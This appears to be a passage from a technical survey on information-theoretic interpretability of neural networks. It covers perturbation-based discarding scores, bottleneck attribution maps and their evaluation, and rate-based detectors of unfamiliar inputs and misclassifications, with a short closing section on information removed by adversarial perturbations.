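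Treating the inputs as independent makes the method miss much of what a layer discards. If T = 2a + 0.1b, raising a by 1 and lowering b by 20 leaves T unchanged, so the layer cannot distinguish between inputs along an infinite line. Independent noise cannot coordinate the changes in a and b, so the method reports only a small region of indistinguishable inputs. Neighbouring pixels and words are far from independent, though Guan and colleagues note that other explanation methods make the same assumption.

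Dividing by δ² can also give the same score to layers that retain very different amounts of information. Compare a layer that copies 1,000 pixels exactly with one that outputs only their average. Each layer responds equally to every pixel, and the division removes the difference in strength between the two layers' responses. With the settings of Ma and colleagues, both layers get σ = 0.12 for every pixel and therefore the same score.

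Ma and colleagues also point out that a layer that adds up all the pixels uses every pixel, but none of them can be recovered from the sum. They therefore propose a second measure, reconstruction uncertainty. A separately trained decoder reconstructs the image from the disturbed representation, and the logarithm of its typical error at each pixel replaces log σᵢ. A pixel that doesn't affect the layer's output can still have low reconstruction uncertainty if its neighbours reveal its colour. In their experiments, networks trained to reconstruct images had discarding scores similar to those of classifiers. We would expect this if the score measures sensitivity, since a network trained for reconstruction has to preserve the image.

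### Comparing words, layers and architectures

The score does avoid one problem with gradients, which can change when a network's weights are rescaled even if its output does not. Ma and colleagues took a VGG-16 network trained to recognise bird species, divided one layer's weights by four and multiplied the next layer's by four. The output and the new scores stayed the same, but the gradient maps changed in magnitude. The same kind of rescaling changed the information estimates for Saxe and colleagues' linear networks, because those estimates assumed noise of a fixed size.

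However, the scale of the inputs matters. Two language networks can compute the same function even if one has embedding values ten times as large as the other's and correspondingly smaller weights in its first layer. Every σ is then ten times larger in the network with the larger embeddings, which adds 3.3 bits for each number in the embedding, or about 2,550 bits for a word with 768 numbers. Guan and colleagues compared models with different embeddings, so patterns within each model are more reliable than differences in the totals between models.

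The first test of the method used a task with a known solution. A small network learned to reverse strings of four letters and was right 81 per cent of the time. At each step, its last hidden layer was most sensitive to the letters the network had just produced and to the matching letters in the original string, which the network needed to find the next letter. Gradients showed the same pattern less clearly.

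They then trained four kinds of network to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive. BERT, which had already learned from a large amount of text, reached 93 per cent accuracy, and the other three reached between 82 and 85 per cent. In one sentence, BERT's early layers discarded words such as "to" and "it", its last layers discarded "enough", and "charm" and "memorable" remained. An LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word, relied mainly on the first half of the same sentence and missed "memorable". Across 100 sentences, the three networks other than BERT often relied on "and", "the" and "a".

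These observations suggest where a network goes wrong, but they do not establish why BERT does better, because it differs from the other networks in architecture, size and earlier training. The scores also describe a layer's representation, and a word can influence the representation without influencing the prediction. A more controlled comparison varied only the penalty on large weights in a small transformer. With the strongest penalty, the last hidden layer retained only the word "rare". With half that penalty, it also retained "charm". Guan and colleagues suggest that the heavily penalised models were less accurate because they had discarded too much information.

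During training, the LSTM's information estimates rose and then fell, which Guan and colleagues interpret as expansion followed by compression. BERT's estimates changed little, and mostly in the last few layers. This shows that the LSTM's layers became less sensitive to perturbed words late in training, but not whether I(X;T) fell.

Ma and colleagues tested the score on image networks by deliberately adding a bottleneck at a known location. They inserted a narrow, eight-channel block with no residual connection into networks that otherwise used residual connections. The modified networks usually discarded more information, and the score rose sharply at the inserted block.

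When Ma and colleagues removed connections from VGG-16 to make it smaller, the discarding score fell, while reconstruction uncertainty changed little. They suggest that the smaller network may have become more sensitive to noise and deliberate attacks, and do not conclude that it retained more information about its input. A low score alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a representation is rich or fragile.

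Shen, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Verifiability and Predictability*, extended the method to three-dimensional objects described by sets of points. They allowed the representation to change by about 2δ², compared with 1.5δ² in Ma and colleagues' work. One of their tests compares the scores for the same object in two orientations, since a network that recognises a shape from any angle should ignore similar points in both. They report that components that process local coordinates or orientation made the scores more consistent under rotation.

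### Foreground, background and distillation

If a network classifies birds, we hope it discards the branches and keeps the bird. Ma and colleagues measure this as the average score of the background pixels minus that of the foreground pixels. VGG networks gave more weight to the background in their early layers than the older, shallower AlexNet did, and more weight to the bird in their later layers.

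Zhang's group used the same contrast to study knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate the representations of a teacher network. In *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* (2020), Cheng, Chen and colleagues asked why students often outperform networks of the same design that learn directly from the data. They divided each image into a 16 × 16 grid, with one σ per cell. A cell counted as a "visual concept" if its score was more than 0.2 (0.25 for AlexNet) below the background average. With natural logarithms, a gap of 0.2 means that the layer tolerates about 18 per cent less noise in that cell than in a typical background cell.

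The table gives the average number of such cells on the bird, in the first fully connected layer of each network.

| Network | Student | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 36.6 | 24.1 |
| VGG-11 | 30.7 | 24.3 |
| VGG-16 | 43.8 | 22.5 |
| VGG-19 | 40.7 | 22.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.0 | 42.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 45.9 | 44.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 44.8 | 45.6 |

Distillation nearly doubled the number of foreground cells in VGG-16 and VGG-19 but made little difference in the ResNets. The directly trained ResNet-152 had slightly more foreground cells than the distilled one in all three fully connected layers.

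Even the large differences may have another cause. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022) state in *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification*, an extended version of the study, that these teachers had first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, while the comparison networks started from scratch. The students therefore benefited indirectly from many more images. When the VGG-16 teacher also started from scratch, the student's advantage on birds shrank to 29.6 foreground cells against 22.5 for the comparison network. On photographs of mammals, the student had slightly fewer foreground cells in one layer (36.0 against 36.5) and more in the next (42.7 against 36.4).

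The main result did not depend on the choice of grid or threshold. Zhang and colleagues repeated the VGG comparison with three grid sizes and three thresholds, and the student always had more foreground cells. Distillation also raised the average number of relevant words from 3.6 to 8.5 for BERT in question answering. But the count fell from 119 to 54 in one layer of a network for three-dimensional objects, and students that imitated only a teacher's ten output values had fewer foreground cells than directly trained networks.

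Zhang and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with the share of these cells on the foreground. But they compared the same student at different epochs, and almost anything that improves during training would also correlate with accuracy.

The cells are also relevant to the claim that networks first fit and then compress. Cheng and colleagues recorded which foreground cells VGG-16 used at any point during training. By the end, the directly trained network still used half of them, and the student about two-thirds. Networks seem to learn some features and drop them later. However, Cheng and colleagues note that training does not divide neatly into a learning phase and a discarding phase, because a network can start using new cells and stop using old ones in the same epoch.

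### Perturbing the weights instead

A layer can be sensitive to a detail that the rest of the network ignores. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, propose a measure that leaves out most of this unused detail. They imagine adding noise to the weights, with the most noise on the weights that matter least, and ask how much information about the input survives. They call the result effective information:

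I_eff(X;T) = I(X;Tₙ),

where Tₙ is the representation that the network computes with weights w + n. The noise n is Gaussian with covariance βF⁻¹. F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how much the network's output probabilities change when the weights change slightly, and β sets the overall amount of noise.

Suppose, for example, that a layer copies two inputs, so that T = (a, b), and later layers ignore the second unit. Input perturbation gives a and b the same score because the representation responds equally to both. Under weight perturbation, even a large amount of noise in the weight into the second unit does not affect the output, so the copy of b adds very little to the effective information. Achille and colleagues use this distinction to explain how a classifier's last layer can hold enough detail to reconstruct the image while the classifier relies on much less.

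Effective information can be finite in a deterministic network, but its value depends on β. Achille and colleagues accept that the choice of noise distribution is arbitrary and compare it to choosing a unit of measurement. They also treat the noise as hypothetical, whereas Shwartz-Ziv's derivation treated the random movement of the weights during training as noise in the finished network.

The main result of Achille and colleagues is that if small changes to the weights hardly affect the output, the effective information in the layers is also low. They derive this for small β, using an approximation that requires each representation to correspond to a narrow range of inputs. They also argue that noisy training steps tend to move a network away from solutions that are very sensitive to changes in their weights. This revives the idea that gradient noise causes compression, but with a different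 quantity in place of I(X;T).

One of their experiments used a model with a single weight that learned to estimate the average of 100 numbers. Smaller batches, which make training noisier, reduced both the Fisher information and the mutual information between the weight and the training data. This result supports the claim that noisy training reduces the information in the weights, but the experiment does not test whether that in turn reduces the effective information in a layer.

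### Information that a limited decoder can use

Another approach asks what somebody could work out from the representation with a particular set of tools. Usable information is the information that a given, limited class of decoders can extract. If V is the class, such as all linear decoders, then

I_V(T→X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|T).

H_V(X|T) is the lowest average log loss that any decoder in V can achieve when predicting X from T. H_V(X) is the lowest average log loss without T. If V contains every possible decoder, H_V(X) − H_V(X|T) equals the ordinary mutual information between X and T.

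When the decoder is restricted to a limited class, usable information can increase from one layer to the next, which the data processing inequality rules out for mutual information. In the earlier synergy example, Y is 1 when exactly one of two random binary digits is 1. A linear decoder gets no usable information about Y from the two digits, but it gets the full bit if a layer outputs Y. Scrambling an image's pixels by a fixed rule leaves mutual information unchanged, but it reduces the usable information for a decoder that looks for patterns among neighbouring pixels.

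### How much of its own input each layer preserves

Spiridonov and colleagues apply this idea to nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. A convolutional layer applies its filters to one small patch of its input at a time. They therefore collected patches, one from each of 48,000 images for every layer, and trained a linear decoder to reconstruct each patch from the layer's output at that position. They measured recoverability as

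R² = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the patches),

using 8,000 patches that the decoder had not trained on. An R² of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average patch.

In seven of the nine networks, R² fell from about 1 in the first layer whose filters cover more than one position to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last such layer. In MobileNetV2, it fell only to 0.66. In EfficientNet-B0, it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 in the last such layer. These figures describe each layer's own input, which earlier layers have already processed, so an R² of 0.4 in a late layer does not mean that 40 per cent of the photograph survives.

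Depth turned out to be a less consistent predictor than the width of the layer relative to its input. A layer with 128 filters that reads patches of 1,152 numbers has to squeeze them into 128, a ratio of 9. But the patches may vary in far fewer than 1,152 independent directions. Spiridonov and colleagues therefore counted the directions needed to account for 98 per cent of the variance and divided that by the number of filters. In ResNet50, four layers with the same nominal ratio of 9 had very different results:

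| Layer in the group | Effective ratio | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 0.38 |

Layers with an effective ratio below 1 had an R² close to 1 at any depth. In such cases, poor recovery reflects the size of the layer more than the effect of training on what it keeps.

To isolate the effect of training, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced the weights of one layer at a time with random ones and measured R² again on the same patches. They did this for the nine ImageNet networks and four trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The trained weights preserved less than random ones in 10 of the 13 networks, but the average difference was small, ranging from −0.10 in AlexNet to +0.04 in one of the CIFAR networks. In several networks it was below 0.01, which they regard as too small to separate from the effect of the decoder.

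This comparison isolates the training of a single layer, since the patches still come from the trained layers before it. Training those earlier layers can also have a large effect, because it changes the patches. In the last layer of ResNet18, R² was 0.93 after training on ten categories and 0.49 after training on a hundred. Averaged over all layers, the gap between the ten-category and hundred-category networks was almost the same with random weights as with trained ones, so it came from what the layers received. The earlier layers may have drawn the ten classes into ten tight groups, so that the patches vary in few directions and are easy to reconstruct. High recoverability in a late layer could then mean that its input contained little detail.

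Small average differences can also hide opposing effects. Spiridonov and colleagues copied one property of the trained weights at a time onto random weights. Copying the directions to which the trained weights respond raised R² in 11 of the 13 networks. Copying the relative strengths of those responses lowered it in all 13, and so did making units active as rarely as in the trained layer. In ResNet50, these three changes shifted R² by +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022, while training as a whole shifted it by only −0.003. No single property accounted for the effect of training in every network.

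The results also depend on the decoder. In layers that squeeze their input, more powerful decoders kept recovering more information, so the reported values are lower bounds. These larger decoders failed both quality checks that Spiridonov and colleagues had set for them in advance. The comparison between trained and random weights was more stable. Switching from the linear decoder to the largest one preserved the sign of the difference in 18 of 20 cases.

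Recoverability and mutual information can also rank layers in opposite orders, because R² gives more weight to directions in which the input varies a lot. For example, an input might have four independent Gaussian directions, one with variance 100 and three with variance 1, with noise of variance 0.01 added to each output. A layer that keeps only the first direction has an R² of 0.97 and retains 6.6 bits of information, while one that keeps only the other three has an R² of 0.03 and retains 10 bits.

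Spiridonov and colleagues found such reversals when they modelled the patches of four ResNet18 layers as Gaussian. They also tested simple encoders on black-and-white patches of nine pixels, for which they could calculate the information exactly. When they paired encoders trained for a task with random encoders, the linear decoder correctly identified the one with more information in only 68 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The small differences between trained and random layers in the ImageNet networks are therefore weak evidence about which retain more information.

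## Attribution maps from a bottleneck inserted in a trained network

Adding noise to the input shows which details a layer responds to, but later layers may ignore some of those details. In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) instead use noise to replace as much of one layer's representation as they can while the network still predicts a chosen class. They then plot the remaining information over the image as an attribution map, which gives each part of the input a score meant to show how much the output depended on it.

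### Replacing features with noise

The method leaves the network's weights unchanged. Schulz and colleagues first run many images through the network and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each unit in one layer. For the image they want to explain, they replace each activation T in that layer with

T′ = λT + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with the same μ and σ. At λ = 1, the activation passes through unchanged. At λ = 0, later layers receive only noise, with the mean and spread that are normal for that unit. Every unit has its own λ, and the method looks for the values that minimise

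cross-entropy + β · (information about T in T′).

The cross-entropy is low when the network gives the chosen class a high probability. Here β multiplies the penalty on information, so a larger β lets less information through, the opposite of its effect in the 1999 objective.

The search starts with every λ at about 0.993, where the noise has almost no effect, and takes ten steps of gradient descent. Each step averages over ten draws of noise. Schulz and colleagues also blur λ across neighbouring positions, because some layers skip parts of their input, which would otherwise leave a grid pattern in the map. They then add up the information in all the units at each position and enlarge the result to the image's size. In the map for a picture of monkeys in a tree, the faces had up to 3 bits per pixel and the tree had almost none.

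### An upper bound on the information

An exact calculation would require the distribution of T′ over all images, which nobody knows for a deep network. Schulz and colleagues therefore use the variational upper bound introduced earlier, with a Gaussian reference q that has the unit's usual μ and σ:

I(T;T′) ≤ E[D(p(t′|T) ‖ q(t′))].

The bound is too high by D(p(t′) ‖ q(t′)), the mismatch between the true distribution and the reference. For each image, D compares two Gaussians, so it has an exact formula. If s = (T − μ)/σ is the standardised activation, each unit costs

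[−ln(1 − λ) + ½((1 − λ)² + λ²s² − 1)] / ln 2 bits.

Suppose s = 2 and λ = 0.5. The mixture has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0 and 1 for the reference, and the bound on retained information is about 1.2 bits. The bound rises to 4.9 bits at λ = 0.9 and falls to 0 at λ = 0, where the two distributions are identical. For an average activation, with s = 0, it is only 0.46 bits at λ = 0.5. Unusual activations give higher values, which is why researchers also use this kind of bound to flag unusual inputs.

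The estimate for one image is one term in an average, and only the average is an upper bound on mutual information. If T is Gaussian and λ is 0.5 for every image, the average estimate is 0.64 bits, while the true information is 0.5. The bound also treats units as independent. For two units that always have the same activation, the estimate would be 1.28 bits, while the true information is only 0.79. Schulz and colleagues present bits as an absolute scale for comparing models and images, but the size of the overestimate can differ between layers and models.

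### Insertion, deletion and other tests

Attribution methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Ordinary networks have no correct map to settle such disagreements, so researchers use indirect tests.

A deletion test removes pixels from the image, starting with those that have the highest scores on the map, and tracks the predicted probability of the class. With a good map, the probability should fall quickly, giving a small area under the probability curve. An insertion test adds pixels to a blank or blurred image in the same order, and a good map should give a large area.

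These tests can disagree too. Suppose an image has four regions, and the network recognises the object whenever it can see region A or region B. The table shows the class probability after each step, from zero to four.

| Order of importance on the map | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| A, C, D, B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The insertion test gives both maps the same score, although the second ranks B last. A bottleneck can easily produce a map like the second, because keeping both A and B takes more bits than keeping one. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard some of the evidence when an image contains several copies of an object.

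The paper's version of the test removes square tiles from the image twice, once starting with the most important tiles and once with the least important, and measures the area between the two curves. The paper also measures localisation as the share of the n highest-scored pixels that fall inside the box around an object, where n is the number of pixels in the box. The table compares the bottleneck at its best setting with three other methods. Integrated gradients adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank one. Guided backpropagation changes the way gradients pass back through ReLU units, and GuidedGrad-CAM combines it with a coarse map from the last convolutional layer.

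| Method | Tiles, ResNet-50 | Tiles, VGG-16 | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 0.571 | 0.585 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| GuidedGrad-CAM | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.515 | 0.493 | 0.388 | 0.373 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.424 | 0.453 | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| Random scores | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The bottleneck and GuidedGrad-CAM score almost the same on tile removal. Schulz and colleagues chose the bottleneck's β and other settings by their score on this test, but used the published settings for the other methods. The bottleneck's lead in localisation is much larger and less affected by that choice.

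But a map can locate objects well without explaining the prediction. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, an accurate map should highlight the tracks and would therefore score low on localisation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, used a different localisation score, on which guided backpropagation reached 0.421 and the bottleneck 0.356. Yet guided backpropagation fails a more basic test, in which researchers replace the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. A map that explains the network should change as the weights do. Schulz and colleagues found that guided backpropagation's maps stayed similar even when much of the network was random. Randomising the last layer alone lowered the similarity of the bottleneck's maps to the originals by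 about 0.4, where 1 means identical.

This check can only show that a method is bad, because a method that drew a new random map each time would pass it.

Deletion and insertion have another weakness. The network was not trained on images with missing pixels, so its output may change because the image is unfamiliar, even if those pixels did not matter. One remedy is to remove the highest-scored pixels from every image in the dataset and retrain the network. When Zhang and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation performed badly, because accuracy did not drop until about 70 per cent of the pixels were gone. The bottleneck did better, as did some methods that produce smooth maps. Smoothing the maps from their own method improved its score, so the score depends partly on smoothness. Retraining also produces a different network, which can learn to recognise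 classes from the shape of the removed area.

The treatment of positive and negative scores also affects how methods rank. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, evaluated eight methods on ResNet-50 by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. When they ranked pixels by the absolute value of their scores, Blur-IG narrowly beat their own method, 0.199 to 0.196. When they used only positive scores, as evidence for the class, their method led 0.234 to 0.085. The study did not include the bottleneck, whose scores are never negative and so cannot mark evidence against a class.

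### Words, pixels and several layers

In *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020), Jiang, Tang and colleagues applied the method to BERT, placing the bottleneck after the ninth of its 12 layers. They removed the highest-scored 11 per cent of tokens and measured how far the probability of the target class fell. On film reviews it fell by 0.229, compared with 0.090 for integrated gradients. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, it fell by 0.374, compared with 0.244 for the best alternative. On news topics the bottleneck did slightly worse than integrated gradients, with a fall of 0.029 compared with 0.036.

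The effectiveness of the maps depended on the choice of layer and of β. In a test on 1,000 film reviews, layers 1, 8 and 9 gave the most effective maps. Jiang and colleagues suggest that words are still separate in layer 1, while layers 8 and 9 hold much of the information needed for the prediction. With β at 10⁻⁶ or below, the map was about as good as one made directly from the activations, without a bottleneck.

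In image networks, a bottleneck in a late layer gives a coarse map that must be enlarged a lot. But in early layers, the bound overestimates the information more severely, so the penalty removes too much. Zhang and colleagues show this with a photograph of a broom, where the broom fades from the map as the bottleneck moves towards the input.

Their solution, InputIBA, has three steps:

1. Insert an ordinary bottleneck in a deep layer and find its λ values.
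2. Search for a mask on the pixels that makes the deep layer behave as it does with that bottleneck. A second network helps by learning to tell the two sets of deep features apart.
3. Use the masked image as the reference for a new bottleneck on the pixels, and take the λ values of that bottleneck as the map.

The maps are much sharper, and the localisation score rose from 0.356 to 0.476. The method also works on an LSTM trained on film reviews, where the ordinary bottleneck highlighted every word of an example sentence. Each image takes 24 seconds on a single graphics card.

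However, the new reference changes what the bits mean. In the earlier example, keeping half of a standardised value of 2 counted as 1.2 bits. If the mask from step 2 lets that pixel through completely, the reference in step 3 is identical to the mixture and the count is 0. InputIBA may produce better maps, but it loses the original method's distinctive guarantee. Its reference depends on the image itself, so the count is no longer an upper bound on what the pixels reveal.

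Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, found that no layer gave the best map consistently across images. In one photograph, the map from one layer of a vision transformer highlighted a barrel, while maps from two later layers highlighted the top and the bottom of the wheels. Their method therefore adds noise in a range of layers, such as layers 4 to 12, instead of just one, and gives each image patch a single λ that applies in all of them.

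For ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, this lowered the deletion score from 17.2 to 13.0 and raised the insertion score from 59.1 to 62.6, both out of 100. It also did best on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures that provides correct answers for comparison.

Hong and colleagues penalise only the information that passes the first of these bottlenecks, to keep the calculation simple. They argue that this limits the average information passed between neighbouring bottlenecks. But the data processing inequality does not imply such a limit, because a layer can also carry information about noise added in the previous layer.

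### Bounded noise on words

*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) returned to adding noise to the input, this time for language models, but measured the effect on the output. For each token in the prompt, the method searches for the strongest noise that leaves the predicted next token unchanged. It then adds noise at the lowest of these strengths to one token at a time, and scores each token by how much the probability of the original prediction falls. Limiting the noise in this way is meant to keep the altered prompts close to the kind of text the model was trained on.

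The tests covered six models with up to 9 billion parameters. On prompts such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", Noiser averaged 1.81 on a scale where 0 means no better than random scores, and the best of nine other methods averaged 0.59. Noiser averaged 5.07 on a second task, against 3.01 for the best other method, and 5.58 against 3.67 on a third.

The evaluation randomly masks parts of the token embeddings in proportion to the scores, which may favour Noiser because it also works by disturbing embeddings. Murphy and Shrestha make a similar point about tabular data, where methods that replace features have an advantage if the test does too.

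Disturbing one token at a time can also miss evidence that is present in more than one token. If either "LeBron" or "James" is enough to predict "basketball", noise on one leaves the other intact, so both may get low scores. A bottleneck disturbs all positions at once, so it has to keep at least one of the two names, though it may give the other a score near zero.

### Does zero bits prove that a region is irrelevant?

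The main attraction of the original method is its guarantee. Schulz and colleagues say that if a region's information is zero, the region is not necessary for the network's prediction. Zero bits means that every unit at that position outputs pure noise, and the network still predicts the class. But they add that information from the region "might still be used when no noise is added". In the example with regions A and B, a map could give zero to either one, although the original network responds to both. Zero therefore means that the network can predict the class without the region, as long as it keeps the information that the map retains elsewhere.

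The network with noise can also behave very differently from the original. ResNet-50 classified 76.0 per cent of images correctly without the bottleneck and 98.4 per cent with it, at the recommended β. The search uses the correct label and can remove evidence for any other class. Suppose a photograph shows a cat and a dog, and the network predicts "dog" when the label is "cat". The bottleneck can replace the dog with noise until the prediction changes to "cat". The dog then gets a score near zero, even though it determined the original prediction. For at least 22 per cent of the images, the map explains a prediction that the original network did not make. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the network's own prediction as the target instead of the correct label, but the search can still remove evidence against that prediction.

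A zero at a position in the layer does not mean that the pixels in the same place contribute no information. In VGG-16, Schulz and colleagues put the bottleneck in a layer where each position stands for 8 × 8 pixels on the map. But the filters up to that layer combine information from 60 × 60 pixels, so each pixel can influence dozens of positions. When noise blocks one position, the others can still pass on information about the pixels beneath it. Transformers have the same problem, because attention moves information between words or patches before the bottleneck. Sharing λ across layers, as Hong and colleagues do, does not undo the mixing in the layers before the first bottleneck.

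A score that looks like zero on the map may not be zero, because the method calculates λ with a function that approaches 0 but never reaches it. A score of 0.016 bits per pixel would be invisible on a scale that runs to 3, but over the 64 pixels of one position it adds up to about one bit, which could be enough to distinguish two classes.

Finally, later layers may receive features unlike those in training. The noise matches each unit's usual mean and variance, but a mixture of noise and activation generally does not. If λ is 0.5 for every image, for example, the mixture has only half the variance of the original activation. Independent noise also disrupts the normal patterns across neighbouring units, and when added after a ReLU it can produce negative values, which the layer never outputs. The network's output on such features is therefore weak evidence of how it handles ordinary images.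 To check a region's zero attribution, researchers can alter that region of the image and run the original network without noise, although the altered image may also be unlike the training images.

### Putting the bottleneck into training

Later layers learn to work with a bottleneck that is present during training. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) trains vision transformers with bottlenecks on the information that attention passes between patches. The results describe a network built for this purpose, so a researcher cannot use the method to explain an existing classifier.

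Shu (2025), in *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Image Classification*, also changes the training, but adds no noise. For each training image, the method calculates how sensitive the network's confidence is to each pixel and uses the result to divide the image into foreground and background. It then penalises variation in sensitivity across the background and encourages images with similar foregrounds to have similar patterns of foreground sensitivity. Shu calls the method "an optimization bias, not classical IB", since it does not estimate mutual information. Training takes about 2.4 times as long.

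Accuracy rose in all 20 combinations of network and dataset, by 0.3 to 2.5 percentage points. Existing attribution methods located objects only slightly better in the new networks, improving the overlap between map and object by at most about one percentage point. In 12 comparisons on photographs of birds, pets and dogs, insertion scores always improved, but deletion scores got worse in nine. These scores are hard to interpret because the classifier changed along with the maps. If training had made the classifier better at recognising partly hidden objects, its confidence would rise sooner as pixels appeared and fall later as they disappeared, even if the maps were no more accurate.

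## Retained information as a warning of unreliable outputs

An attribution map helps someone who already doubts an output. Researchers find doubtful outputs with detectors, which score every output and flag those beyond a threshold. Several groups have based these scores on how much information a network retains about its input.

Most of them report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random error above a random correct output. Guessing gives 0.5. A useful detector needs more than a high AUROC. A classifier's low confidence is already a warning, so a new score has to add information beyond that confidence. It also has to work, with the same threshold, on data unlike the data its designers used. Suppose errors score 5 and correct outputs 3 on one dataset, while errors score 2 and correct outputs 1 on another. The AUROC is 1 on both, but a threshold of 4 catches every error on the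 first dataset and none on the second.

### The rate of an unfamiliar input

A variational bottleneck is a network that turns each input x into a distribution p(t|x) instead of a single representation. Its training objective penalises information about the input through the variational upper bound discussed earlier. For one input, the penalty is the rate,

R(x) = D(p(t|x) ‖ r(t)).

Training fits the reference r to the representations of the training inputs, so an input whose representation is far from them has a high rate. If r is a standard Gaussian and p(t|x) is a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, the rate is 2.6 bits when p(t|x) is centred at 0 and 9.1 bits when centred at 3.

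Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018), in *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, tested the rate as a detector of unfamiliar inputs. They trained a network whose T consists of three numbers on FashionMNIST, then mixed FashionMNIST test images with other kinds of images. They compared the rate with the entropy of the output probabilities from both the bottleneck network and an ordinary one. They also tried temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant, here 100, before turning them into probabilities. The table gives the AUROC for each score.

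| What the score should flag | Ordinary network, entropy | Ordinary network, temperature scaling | Bottleneck, entropy | Bottleneck, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.873 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.976 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.732 | 0.889 | 0.832 | 0.927 |
| Clothes flipped left to right | 0.660 | 0.678 | 0.657 | 0.687 |
| Clothes upside down | 0.856 | 0.921 | 0.864 | 0.897 |
| Misclassified clothes | 0.913 | 0.747 | 0.912 | 0.847 |

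The rate detected all four kinds of unfamiliar image better than ordinary entropy did, but temperature scaling, which needs no special training, beat the rate on two of them. The low scores for left-to-right flips are partly reasonable, because a mirrored T-shirt is still a normal T-shirt. The rate rose clearly for flipped footwear, which mostly faces left in the training images.

The rate was worse than entropy at identifying misclassified clothes, because an unfamiliar input is not necessarily hard to classify. A handbag with an unusually long handle had a high rate even though the network's prediction was confident. Other images had low rates, although the predictions for them were split between two classes. In a smaller version of the network, only five of the ten highest-rate images were upside down. Two of the others each showed two pairs of trousers, and the network classified both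 correctly.

Compression can also remove the evidence that an input is unfamiliar. Suppose every training input in the earlier three-digit example ends in 00, and T keeps only the first digit. The new input 011 then gets the same representation as the familiar 000, and therefore the same rate.

### Distance from a codebook

Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification*, replaced the single reference with a codebook of k reference distributions q₁, …, q_k. They took the idea from rate-distortion theory, which asks how few bits can describe some data to a given accuracy. Here the data are the distributions p(t|x) of the training inputs. An input belongs to entry j of the codebook with probability

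π(j|x) = π(j) / Z(x) · exp(−α D[p(t|x) ‖ q_j(t)]),

where π(j) is the entry's overall share and α sets how strongly distance counts. The formula has the same form as the one from 1999, but D now compares representations instead of forecasts of Y. The uncertainty score is the average of D over the entries, weighted by these probabilities. With one entry, the method reduces to the variational bottleneck.

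The score from a network trained on CIFAR-10 with ten codebook entries was tested on detecting photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different categories. Its AUROC was 0.922, compared with 0.916 for an ensemble of five networks and 0.892 for one ordinary network. A variational bottleneck with a ten-part reference reached only 0.663. It also did much worse than the ordinary network at detecting photographs of house numbers (0.715 against 0.956). The rate's success on small pictures of clothing did not extend to colour photographs, at least in this implementation.

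The codebook score also predicted the network's own mistakes on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.930, but the ensemble's output entropy did better, at 0.951. On ImageNet the codebook score was slightly higher, at 0.868 against 0.861. For that test, however, Apostolopoulou and colleagues had changed the training to push misclassified training images away from the codebook, so the distance was partly trained to detect errors. The two systems also made different mistakes, since the ensemble classified 78.4 per cent of images correctly and the codebook network 76.1 per cent. The main comparisons omit the codebook network's own output entropy, so they don't show what the distance adds to it.

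### Information that an attacker can remove

Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give a wrong answer. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, asked how much information such changes can remove. They defined representation vulnerability as

RV = max [I(X;T) − I(X′;T′)],

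where X′ is any altered version of the inputs in which each has moved by at most ε, and T′ is the resulting representation. This is a warning about a whole network, and it doesn't identify individual outputs that may be wrong.

They proved that if all classes are equally common, no classifier that reads T can have an accuracy under attack above

(I(X;T) − RV + 1) / log₂|Y|,

with information in bits. With ten classes, a network that keeps 1.56 bits under the worst attack cannot exceed 77 per cent. The converse does not hold. Suppose T contains 20 bits, only one of which says which of two classes is right, and an attacker can erase that bit. The remaining 19 bits put the limit far above 100 per cent, although the classifier can now only guess.

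Zhu and colleagues used MINE to estimate information in the last layer of deterministic image networks, where I(X;T) is normally infinite and the difference between two such values is undefined. MINE tends to underestimate large values. If it underestimates the remaining information, the calculated limit on accuracy is too strict, so these limits are not guarantees.

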